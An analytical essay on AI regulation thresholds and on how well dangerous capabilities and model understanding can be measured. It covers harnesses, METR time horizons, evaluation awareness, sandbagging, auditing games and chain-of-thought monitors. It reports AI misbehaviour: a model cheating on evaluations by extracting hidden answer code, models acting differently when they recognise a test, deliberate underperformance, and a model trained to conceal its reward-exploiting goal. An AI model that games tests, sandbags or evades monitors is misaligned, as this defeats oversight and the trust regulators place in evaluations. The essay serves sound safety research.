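The minimum rule is simple, but someone still has to decide what counts as a 1. A regulator that accepted a vague monitoring plan would approve the same systems as before.

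### The comparison with human experts

Konrad and colleagues point out that societies already rely on experts whose minds nobody can inspect. A surgeon has to pass examinations and practise under supervision, but she doesn't have to explain how her brain works. She can lose her licence if her results are bad.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistic standard. People readily give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons often differ from the real causes. A loan officer may decide on a hunch and then sincerely cite the applicant's income. Zerilli and colleagues would therefore prefer that machines give reasons, as people do, rather than describe the system's architecture. Young (2022) reports that psychologists led by Andrea Bonezzi think people demand more of algorithms because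 they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Unlike surgeons, software can be copied. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each employ a different surgeon, and each surgeon independently has a 1% chance of a dangerous blind spot. On average 10 hospitals are affected, and there is practically no chance that all of them are. If the hospitals instead use copies of one model with the same 1% chance, the average is still 10, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 are affected. A defender of equal standards can fairly reply that the stakes should set the standard, and that a general whose orders affect millions should also face more scrutiny than a surgeon. But by that reasoning, a widely copied model needs stricter checks than any one surgeon.

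Unlike a model, a surgeon also has a career and savings to lose. Konrad and colleagues place responsibility on the organisation that puts the model to a particular use, which works if that organisation can control the model and pay for the damage. The argument that machines need no threat of punishment because they have no selfish motives assumes that a model's tendencies are harmless, which people who worry about loss of control doubt.

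The most important difference between humans and AI systems may be that humans have more in common with one another. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* argues that human opacity is stable and much the same from person to person, because human minds evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems change quickly and come from very different data and instructions. An examiner who passes a medical student can assume much that the exam didn't test, such as an ordinary understanding of what patients want. That assumption is much less safe with a model. Hill concludes that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency because its hidden processes are less predictable, a reason that would apply to any decision-maker.

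Engineers can also redesign a machine, which makes its inner workings more useful to know. On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed and killed 189 people, the stability system relied heavily on one sensor, which sent a wrong signal. Saying that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing too steeply would have been accurate, but engineers needed to know about the sensor to prevent another crash. That system was a conventional control program, though, and engineers can't trace a neural network's faults as easily.

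### Certifying a system without opening it

*Bounding the Black Box* describes a way to check outputs that could supply the verifier strength in Konrad and colleagues' scheme. A public authority first chooses an acceptable failure probability, $\delta$, and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. This choice is a value judgement, like setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in return for faster travel. The developer then has to show statistically that the system's failure probability does not exceed $\delta$ in those conditions.

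The paper's example is a car's emergency braking system, which must recognise pedestrians. A tester takes images that the network classifies correctly and adds random disturbances such as glare, lens scratches or sensor noise. For each disturbed image, the tester records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical adjustment, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often the network would misclassify a disturbed image, even if such errors are too rare to appear in the sample.

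Averaging over $n$ original images gives an estimated failure rate $\hat{p}$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result, then adds a margin for the luck of the sample. With confidence $1-\alpha$, the true rate $P$ satisfies

$$P \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

and the system passes if the right-hand side is no more than $\delta$.

At 99% confidence, about 23,000 images reduce the margin to 0.01. But the paper adopts aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours for its example, and a margin of $10^{-9}$ would take about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images. Hoeffding's inequality is known to be conservative, but a tester who simply counted failures would still need about 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure to support a limit of $10^{-9}$ with the same confidence. The case study is a proof of concept and doesn't certify a real braking system. The method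 looks more practical for failure rates nearer 1 in 100 than 1 in a billion.

It also suits image classifiers better than language models. When researchers added random typing errors to text, language models' confidence scores often failed to follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer held. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth in one check. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range, and the paper leaves open how to govern general-purpose models. A regulator could reasonably use the method for the diagnostic system, but it doesn't limit misuse.

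### Covering the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger for regulation on the company. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than \$1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory because of something its maker does.

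Their best argument concerns incentives. If finding a dangerous property in a model brings strict duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. A company's spending doesn't depend on what its tests find, so a spending trigger avoids the problem. (A transparency criterion could avoid it too, if the strict duties applied until the developer showed that it understood the model.)

A company trigger also covers dangers that come from several models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Together the two could pose a serious risk, even if each passed a test alone. Under their approach, the law could require the developer to report regularly on new capabilities and propensities in any of its systems, without having to define when a changed model counts as a new one.

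A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the law can already treat companies under common control as one, and that such tricks would be obvious among so few firms. But they admit that they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models from smaller developers. This is a serious gap for misuse, because a criminal doesn't need the most advanced model if an older one is good enough.

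The trigger also depends partly on capability. The sample rule counts only research aimed at models that would match or surpass typical human thinking across many tasks, so high spending is partly a sign of ability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats development cost, benchmark results and number of users as alternative bases for a threshold. It suggests that a threshold based on tests of relevant capabilities may be appropriate when the aim is to discourage misuse of those capabilities.

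### Harm before anyone authorises a use

Permits for particular uses do little about harm that happens before those uses begin. A model might learn to deceive its developers during training, or thieves might copy it before release. Konrad and colleagues' scheme could treat a developer's internal use as a deployment and make the developer responsible, but it is much harder to apply to a training run, which has no approved domain and no customers who could appeal. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly criticize use-based rules because users can do little about dangerous properties that a model acquired in training.

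Regulating the developer works much better here, because the rules can apply before the company has trained the model. A regulator could ask how the company protects its models from theft, checks for sabotage by staff and monitors its own use of AI. But the regulator couldn't tell from the answers which training run to stop.

Other proposals would require permission earlier. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers approval for training as well as release. It would also have developers make a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) before development begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would allow only developers who accept oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems, which it identifies using compute as a proxy. An early permit therefore still requires a forecast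 of what the model will be able to do, or good reasons to expect it to behave well.

### Agents with no single domain

An office assistant that answers email, writes code and pays invoices doesn't belong to one domain. Konrad and colleagues reply that training a model for general use doesn't make every use of it permissible. A company could use a model to draft letters while the law barred the same model from diagnosing patients unsupervised, and each organisation would be responsible for how it used the model.

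This works well for a hospital or a bank, but less well when an agent moves through several domains in a few minutes on a single instruction. Konrad and colleagues would measure domain coverage by the share of logged requests that fall within the declared purpose. If an agent receives 100,000 requests a month and 99% are within its purpose, all the dangerous requests could be among the other 1,000.

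A regulator could instead define the scope by what the agent may do, such as preparing payments that a person must approve. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) expects that compliance for agents will depend more on reconstructing their inputs, tool use, approvals and outcomes than on their written reasoning. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) would let regulators suspend a permit after a serious incident or when a system changes beyond its approved scope. Required approvals can stop a harmful action before it happens, but records and suspensions mostly help after something has gone wrong.

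None of this reaches a criminal who downloads a model and runs it privately. Konrad and colleagues place the duties on whoever builds a model into important work, and accept that enforcement is harder when anyone can obtain the model. Someone planning an attack won't apply for a permit, so a regulator who wants to prevent the attack has to know what the model can do before its developer releases it.

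## Whether dangerous capabilities can be measured

Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't prove that the model lacks one. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts this among the fundamental limitations of AI evaluation. This limitation weakens the best argument for a capability trigger, which is that the chance of harm can't exceed the chance that the model is able to cause it. The argument requires an upper bound on the model's ability, but tests provide only a lower bound. The practical value of a capability threshold depends on how far apart the two bounds are.

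### What a failed test leaves open

A model's score depends on the prompt, the tools, the computing time and any extra training that testers give it. If $S(e)$ is the score with a particular setup $e$, testers report the best score among the setups they tried, $E$. The model's capability is the best score among all possible setups, so, leaving luck aside,

$$\max_{e \in E} S(e) \;\le\; \max_{\text{all } e} S(e)$$

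Testing a model in another setup can raise its best measured score but can't lower it. That score can be far below what the model is capable of. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that improvements after the main training run can add as much ability as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Grey and Segerie add that seemingly trivial changes to a prompt's format can also change a score.

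Repeated attempts matter too. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, its chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A criminal who can see whether an attack worked can keep trying, although this helps less if each failure is expensive or alerts the target.

A handful of failures is also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. METR runs each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a true success rate of 39% would fail all six runs about 5% of the time. METR combines results from more than a hundred tasks, which makes its overall estimates steadier. A regulator worried about one dangerous task can't combine results this way and needs many more runs of that task.

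### One model, two scores

A *harness* is the software that passes information between a model and a task, and it often determines what the model can remember. In September 2026, the organisation ARC Prize published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, each from a different harness.

The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its goal and reach it, and the score depends on how few actions this takes compared with a human. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for different amounts of reasoning:

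| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit in its memory. Changing the harness made far more difference than changing the amount of reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Astra did better in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The best run also cost less, at about \$19,000 instead of \$26,000.

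OpenAI had found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

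ARC Prize now reports both scores because they have different uses. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for comparing models. Mixing the two scores can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage did this by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The comparable score for Astra was 62.7%.

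The higher score is more relevant for a trigger, because a criminal with access to a model would use whatever setup works best. This is a problem for the method that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed to the European Commission, which specifies exactly how to run each benchmark. Fixed instructions make it harder for developers to understate what a model can do, but they may also lock in a setup that misses much of its ability. A regulator could treat the score from the official setup as a minimum and raise it if another setup does better. However, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for anything dangerous, and the gap between harnesses could be much smaller on a test of chemistry knowledge, for example.

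### Tasks too short for the model

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures, which has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, $a$ sets the steepness of the curve and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$, the chance is one half.

The curve is reliable only if the test includes enough tasks near the horizon. The current set, introduced in January, has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, the results can't reliably show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

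GPT-5.6 Sol added a second difficulty in June 2026 by cheating more than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends enormously on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
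|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Too far beyond the reliable range |

All three rules have drawbacks. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, even if finding the loophole took skill. Discarding these attempts leaves no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

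The scoring rule also affects comparisons with other models. Under the usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats. A capability test may therefore partly measure how a model tends to behave.

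METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. This is a sensible judgement, but such judgements are least reliable when a model breaks the trend, which is when a regulator most needs a good measurement. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

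Still, the result could be good enough for some thresholds. A trigger at four hours would cover Sol under every scoring rule, since even the lowest interval starts at five hours. At 50 hours, whether the trigger covered Sol would depend on the scoring rule.

The records of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting errors in them could reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

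A model's horizon in one field is also a poor guide to its horizon in another. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. A model with a ten-hour horizon for software might have a horizon of only 6 to 15 minutes for such tasks. This is a reason to test each dangerous ability directly instead of inferring it from general skill.

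### What a regulator can do with "cannot rule out"

Developers often have to act before their tests give a clear answer. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and introduced monitoring for risky actions wherever the model acted as an agent, including during training. After more tests, including assessments by experts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level.

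A law could build on this sequence by giving the uncertain cases a status of their own. Suppose $T$ is the threshold, $L$ is the ability that tests have demonstrated, and $U$ is the highest ability that the evidence leaves reasonably possible. The rule would be

$$\text{Duties} = \begin{cases} \text{strict} & \text{if } L \ge T \\ \text{provisional} & \text{if } L < T \le U \\ \text{ordinary} & \text{if } U < T \end{cases}$$

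Provisional duties might include protecting the model from theft, limiting its access to networks and delaying its release while testing continues.

This would reduce the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan see in triggers based on test findings, that developers can benefit from not looking for dangerous capabilities. Under the three-part rule, weak tests leave a wide gap between $L$ and $U$, which keeps the provisional duties in force. A developer who thinks its model is harmless therefore has a reason to test it thoroughly.

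Choosing $U$ is difficult because no number of failures can prove that an ability is absent. A regulator who took "cannot rule out" literally would never release any model from the provisional duties. The law would have to state what evidence is enough, such as repeated failure to elicit the ability by independent experts who had a set number of weeks, good tools and permission to train the model further. That standard would include a judgement about acceptable risk, but the judgement would be public.

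Within 25 days, the precautions in Astra's case turned out to be justified. One case doesn't show how often such precautions would be justified, and Anthropic had no such confirmation when it took similar ones with Claude Opus 4.

### Models that recognise a test

Testers want a model to behave as it would in ordinary use, but it may not if it can tell that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) were the first to systematically measure this ability, called *evaluation awareness*. They collected 1,000 records of conversations and agent tasks from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models whether each came from a test or from real use.

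The results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

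Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether someone needed the answer for a practical purpose, and used the share of answers that indicated a test as the model's score for that record. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. This is better evidence that models are improving at recognizing tests than a comparison with the 2025 study, which used different records and questions.

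Measuring awareness also required careful elicitation, because questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another. Using the same set for every model lowered some results by up to 0.08. The choice of real-use records also mattered, because every model rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

These studies asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on awareness in normal use, if the models answered honestly.

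A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it has noticed that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a pattern in the internal activity of each of six open models that distinguished test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's written outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal pattern barely predicted which outputs contained one. The pattern may partly reflect differences in style, since the test prompts came from an honesty benchmark and the real ones from ordinary chats. It does seem to affect behaviour somewhat, because artificially strengthening it made several models more likely to write about being tested.

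A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts tests of capability less than tests of propensity. The model can still show what it is able to do, but it may not behave as it normally would. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites tests for scheming in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning.

However, a model that recognises a test can also distort its capability score. It may look for ways to exploit the scoring, which can make it seem more able than it is, or it may deliberately score low. Grey and Segerie report research showing that people can make models score low on tests of dangerous abilities but not on other tests.

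METR checked for such problems in its evaluation of GPT-5 by having an AI system review the model's written reasoning. It also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about the model. METR reported in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that both steps increased its confidence in the measured capabilities. This capability test therefore relied partly on monitorability and on the developer's cooperation.

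### Why ability is harder to fake than good intentions

To deal with faking, Hubinger proposes in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that evaluators train the model on the test task before measuring it. This can correct for a model that pretends to be weak, but not for one that pretends to behave well. He argues that how well it works depends on the kind of training.

In the more reliable kind of test, evaluators collect examples of a task with correct answers, divide them at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. To keep deliberately underperforming, the model would have to control how training changes it, which Hubinger calls *gradient hacking*. He thinks this is so difficult that evaluators can probably trust these tests until models are well beyond human ability, unless a model can, for example, edit its own parameters.

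This kind of training needs examples, and nobody has examples of an attack that no human could carry out. Evaluators can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training rewards the successful ones, so evaluators only need to recognise success. But if the model never makes a successful attempt, there is nothing to reward, which Hubinger calls *exploration hacking*. He suggests training the model first on easier human examples and then using reinforcement learning to improve on them. This works only if the model can't reliably tell which tasks humans can demonstrate.

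Sol's behaviour suggests another limit. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores highly, so it could teach a model to exploit a flawed test instead of performing the task. Further training may also give the model a new ability, in which case the result would overstate what ordinary customers can do with the model, though perhaps not what a well-funded thief could do after stealing it.

Evaluators also can't train a model without suitable access, so the argument gives little support to capability tests that outsiders run through an ordinary customer account. When evaluators do have suitable access, Hubinger still seems right that capability tests have a partial defence against faking that tests of intentions lack. This favours capability as a trigger for regulation, even though neither kind of test is fully reliable.

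### How compute drifts away from ability

Training compute avoids these problems because a model can't influence the figure by behaving differently. The weakness of a compute threshold is that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, as developers find better training methods and data.

Suppose efficiency improves $g$-fold a year. After $t$ years, a model trained with compute $C$ matches one that would have needed

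$$C_{\text{equivalent}} = g^t \times C$$

at the start. If $g = 3$ and $t = 3$, the factor is 27. A model just under the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations would then be as capable as a model that originally needed almost $2.7 \times 10^{26}$, which is above even California's threshold. The result is very sensitive to $g$. Over the same three years, a value of 2 would give a factor of 8, and a value of 5 would give 125. The true value may also differ between abilities, so a threshold could drift faster for hacking than for chemistry.

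Methods applied after the main training run widen the gap between training compute and capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as the main run. A developer that used $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations for the main run could add 1% for fine-tuning and stay below the European threshold. If the fine-tuning had the 5- to 20-fold effect the paper cites, the model would perform like one trained with $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The 1% figure may be out of date, since OpenAI now describes large reinforcement-learning runs for its frontier models.

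Lowering the threshold to offset these gains would bring in many smaller developers, because the EU would have to reduce its figure to about $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ operations to cancel a 27-fold improvement. *Training Compute Thresholds* also gives reasons to raise a threshold over time, such as evidence that the models just above it are fairly harmless, or better defences in society. It reports that the compute used for the largest models grows about fourfold a year, or 64-fold in three years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, while the models just below it become more capable. The paper recommends that regulators update the figure as the technology changes.

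### Which errors margins and repeat tests can repair

A trigger doesn't need an exact measurement, because an error matters only if it puts a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Wrongly exempting a dangerous model is also worse than wrongly including a weak one, because a regulator can lift duties after further testing, but nobody can take back a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. Regulators should therefore worry more about weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance and compute drift, which all lead to wrong exemptions, than about cheating that inflates a score.

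Repeating a test corrects only some of these errors. Averaging more runs reduces the effect of luck, but a hundred runs of Astra in the Standard harness would only measure the lower score more precisely. Retesting is more useful when something has changed, such as the available tools or the amount of further training. Testers also need new tasks once a model can complete most of the old ones.

A margin below the threshold can allow for progress between tests. If a model's time horizon doubles every $d$ months as developers improve it, and tests are $m$ months apart, a regulator that wants to act before the horizon reaches $T$ should set the trigger at

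$$\frac{T}{2^{m/d}}$$

Suppose the limit were 40 hours, the doubling time four months and the interval between tests six months. The trigger would then be about 14 hours. The lower trigger also helps because METR's tasks still work in that range, whereas they are unreliable around 40 hours. METR has already looked ahead in a similar way in its assessments. Its evaluation of GPT-5 also covered further incremental development of similar models, and METR later judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be such an improvement.

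A margin for weak elicitation is harder to choose. The better settings multiplied Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by about 2.9, and the better harness multiplied Astra's best score on the non-public games by about 1.6. A margin based on one model could easily be wrong for the next, so testing with the strongest setup available is safer.

No safety margin is large enough if a model can hide an ability completely. The remedies are to train the model further, examine its internals and scrutinize its reasoning, all of which depend on some of the openness that a transparency criterion would require.

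## Whether understanding of a model can be measured

No existing score could show that people understand a powerful model well enough to exempt it from strict duties. Researchers do have partial measures. They can test an explanation of how a small model works, count how often investigators find a planted flaw, and check how often a model's written reasoning reveals its misbehaviour. These measures are better at showing that understanding is lacking than that it is sufficient.

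### What a usable score needs

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger requires a measure of understanding to be, among other things, independent of any one research method and sensitive to dangerous failures. A legal trigger also needs a score that developers can't raise without understanding the model better, and a pass mark that a court could apply. Training compute meets all of these requirements fairly well except sensitivity to danger.

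That connection is hard for transparency scores too, because most of them are averages, which Hubinger warned against. Suppose an explanation accounts perfectly for what a model does on 99,999 of every 100,000 inputs but misses the remaining one, on which the model sabotages its operator's work. If every input counts equally, the explanation scores 99.999%, so raising the pass mark from 90% to 99% wouldn't make it fail.

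### Testing an explanation by swapping parts

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes the method that comes closest to scoring an explanation of a model. Researchers start with a hypothesis about which parts of a network produce a behaviour and what each part computes. They then replace a part's output with the output it gave on a different input, wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference. If the network performs much worse, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

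For example, suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or second is greater than 3. Researchers think that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C does nothing useful. When the network processes (5, 6, 7), they can replace A's output with the one it gave for (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both cases. They can replace C's output with one from any input at all. The method makes as many swaps as the hypothesis allows, all at once, and calculates

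$$\text{Performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{swapped}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

where $L$ is the network's average error. $L_{\text{normal}}$ is the error without swaps, $L_{\text{swapped}}$ is the error with them, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the error when someone has shuffled the correct answers. A result of 100% means that the swaps did no harm.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Two partial versions of its hypothesis recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, while the full version, which made more detailed claims, recovered 72%. The team also studied *induction*, in which a model notices that a phrase has appeared before and predicts that it will continue the same way. Their initial hypothesis about how a two-layer language model does this recovered only 35%. They raised this to 86%, partly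 by allowing information to travel along additional pathways, which meant that the revised hypothesis ruled out less in that respect.

Hubinger identified the loophole this creates at its extreme. A developer could claim that every detail of the model matters. That explanation permits no swap that could change anything, so it recovers 100% of the performance and scores higher than every explanation in Redwood's study, without telling anyone how the model works.

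An obvious repair is to penalise large explanations, and a comment on *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* describes experiments at Redwood that did this. In a simple version, the score would be

$$\text{Score} = \text{performance recovered} - \lambda \times \text{share of the model used}$$

Suppose a useful explanation recovers 90% of the performance using 10% of the model. With a size penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$, it scores 85 and the empty claim that everything matters scores 50. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the useful explanation scores 89.5 and the empty one scores 95. The regulator would therefore need to justify the penalty as well as the pass mark. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* takes a related approach, testing separately whether an explanation preserves the behaviour and whether it contains anything unnecessary.

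Even with a penalty, causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the test data. If every customer conversation in the data is also supervised, "the model is honest with customers" and "the model is honest when supervised" will get the same score. The difference between those explanations could be decisive when assessing the risk of loss of control.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later said the project's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research within months. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. A commenter replied that earlier explanations of small models that do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the test. The two views are compatible, and neither gives a regulator a way to score an explanation of a frontier model.

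### Finding flaws that someone planted

Shlegeris recommends judging tools that use a model's internals by how much they help with practical tasks. Auditing games test tools in this way. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this goal. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model.

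*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams auditing a model found its hidden objective. The teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. An auditor's score for understanding may therefore depend on what the developer agrees to share.

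Later games varied the flaws and the investigators. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team could identify models that deliberately scored below their ability. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit process. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced human investigators with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game thousands of times.

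| Game | Investigators | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | One hidden goal | Three teams found it |
| Taylor and colleagues | One human team | Underperformance in some of five models | One model classified correctly, then two when the team could also train the models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | A human with an AI agent | Open sabotage in three of five models | All five classified correctly |
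| Sheshadri and colleagues | An AI agent | 14 behaviours across 56 models | 35.5% of attempts succeeded with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |

In 160 person-hours, the team in Taylor and colleagues' game judged only one of five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would get 2.5 right on average. It flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two real underperformers. Further training was better at removing the problem than at identifying it, because a single correct example restored the full performance of every model that was holding back, but training also improved some harmless models. This supports Hubinger's argument that training can reveal a hidden ability. It doesn't show that the testers understood the models, since they could restore performance without knowing which ones had been holding back. A model that underperforms for reasons of its own might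 also resist such training better.

In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, the agent could make ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour. These behaviours ranged from flattery to a secret preference for one country's interests. The best tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts and collected the answers, without looking inside the models being tested. Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with stronger training against confessing.

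The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had created the flaw. Average success across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. A regulator who audits a real model doesn't know which group it resembles, and this affects how much a clean audit is worth. If $p$ is the chance beforehand that a model has a hidden flaw, $s$ is the chance that auditors would find it, and they never raise false alarms, the chance that a model with a clean audit still has the flaw is

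$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1 - ps}$$

If we assume an initial chance of 10%, a detection rate of 58% reduces it to about 4.5%, while a rate of 22% reduces it only to about 8%.

Treutlein and colleagues' perfect result is encouraging but comes from few models. An audit process that detected 37% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5% of the time. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and concealment is the main worry with deceptive alignment. Redwood Research similarly objects that the auditing games Anthropic cited in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview are "not clearly representative".

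Still, these games could help regulators license auditors. A regulator could give an auditing team models with secretly planted flaws and measure the team's error rate by recording both its successes and its false alarms. Applying that rate to a frontier model would require assuming that flaws that arise by accident are about as easy to find as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted flaws may be easier to find, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces.

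### Measuring what the written reasoning gives away

A model's written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the real causes of the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause. According to Konrad and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models often didn't mention such hints when they used them.

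Monitorability is a less demanding standard, because a monitor can catch cheating without a full account of the model's reasons. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures it with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Some use hints, some use mathematics problems that can be solved in only a few ways, and some involve cheating that the testers can verify without reading the model's reasoning.

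The underlying paper, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduces a metric that combines the two ways a monitor can be right:

$$\text{Monitorability} = \text{share of real cases flagged} \times \text{share of innocent cases cleared}$$

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears no innocent cases. One that flags 90% of real cases and clears 99% of innocent ones gets a high score, 0.89. If a company's agents perform a million tasks a day and misbehave in 10 of them, this monitor would catch nine and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Whether 0.89 should be a pass depends on how many alarms people can investigate and how much harm the missed case could do, so one pass mark is unlikely to suit every use.

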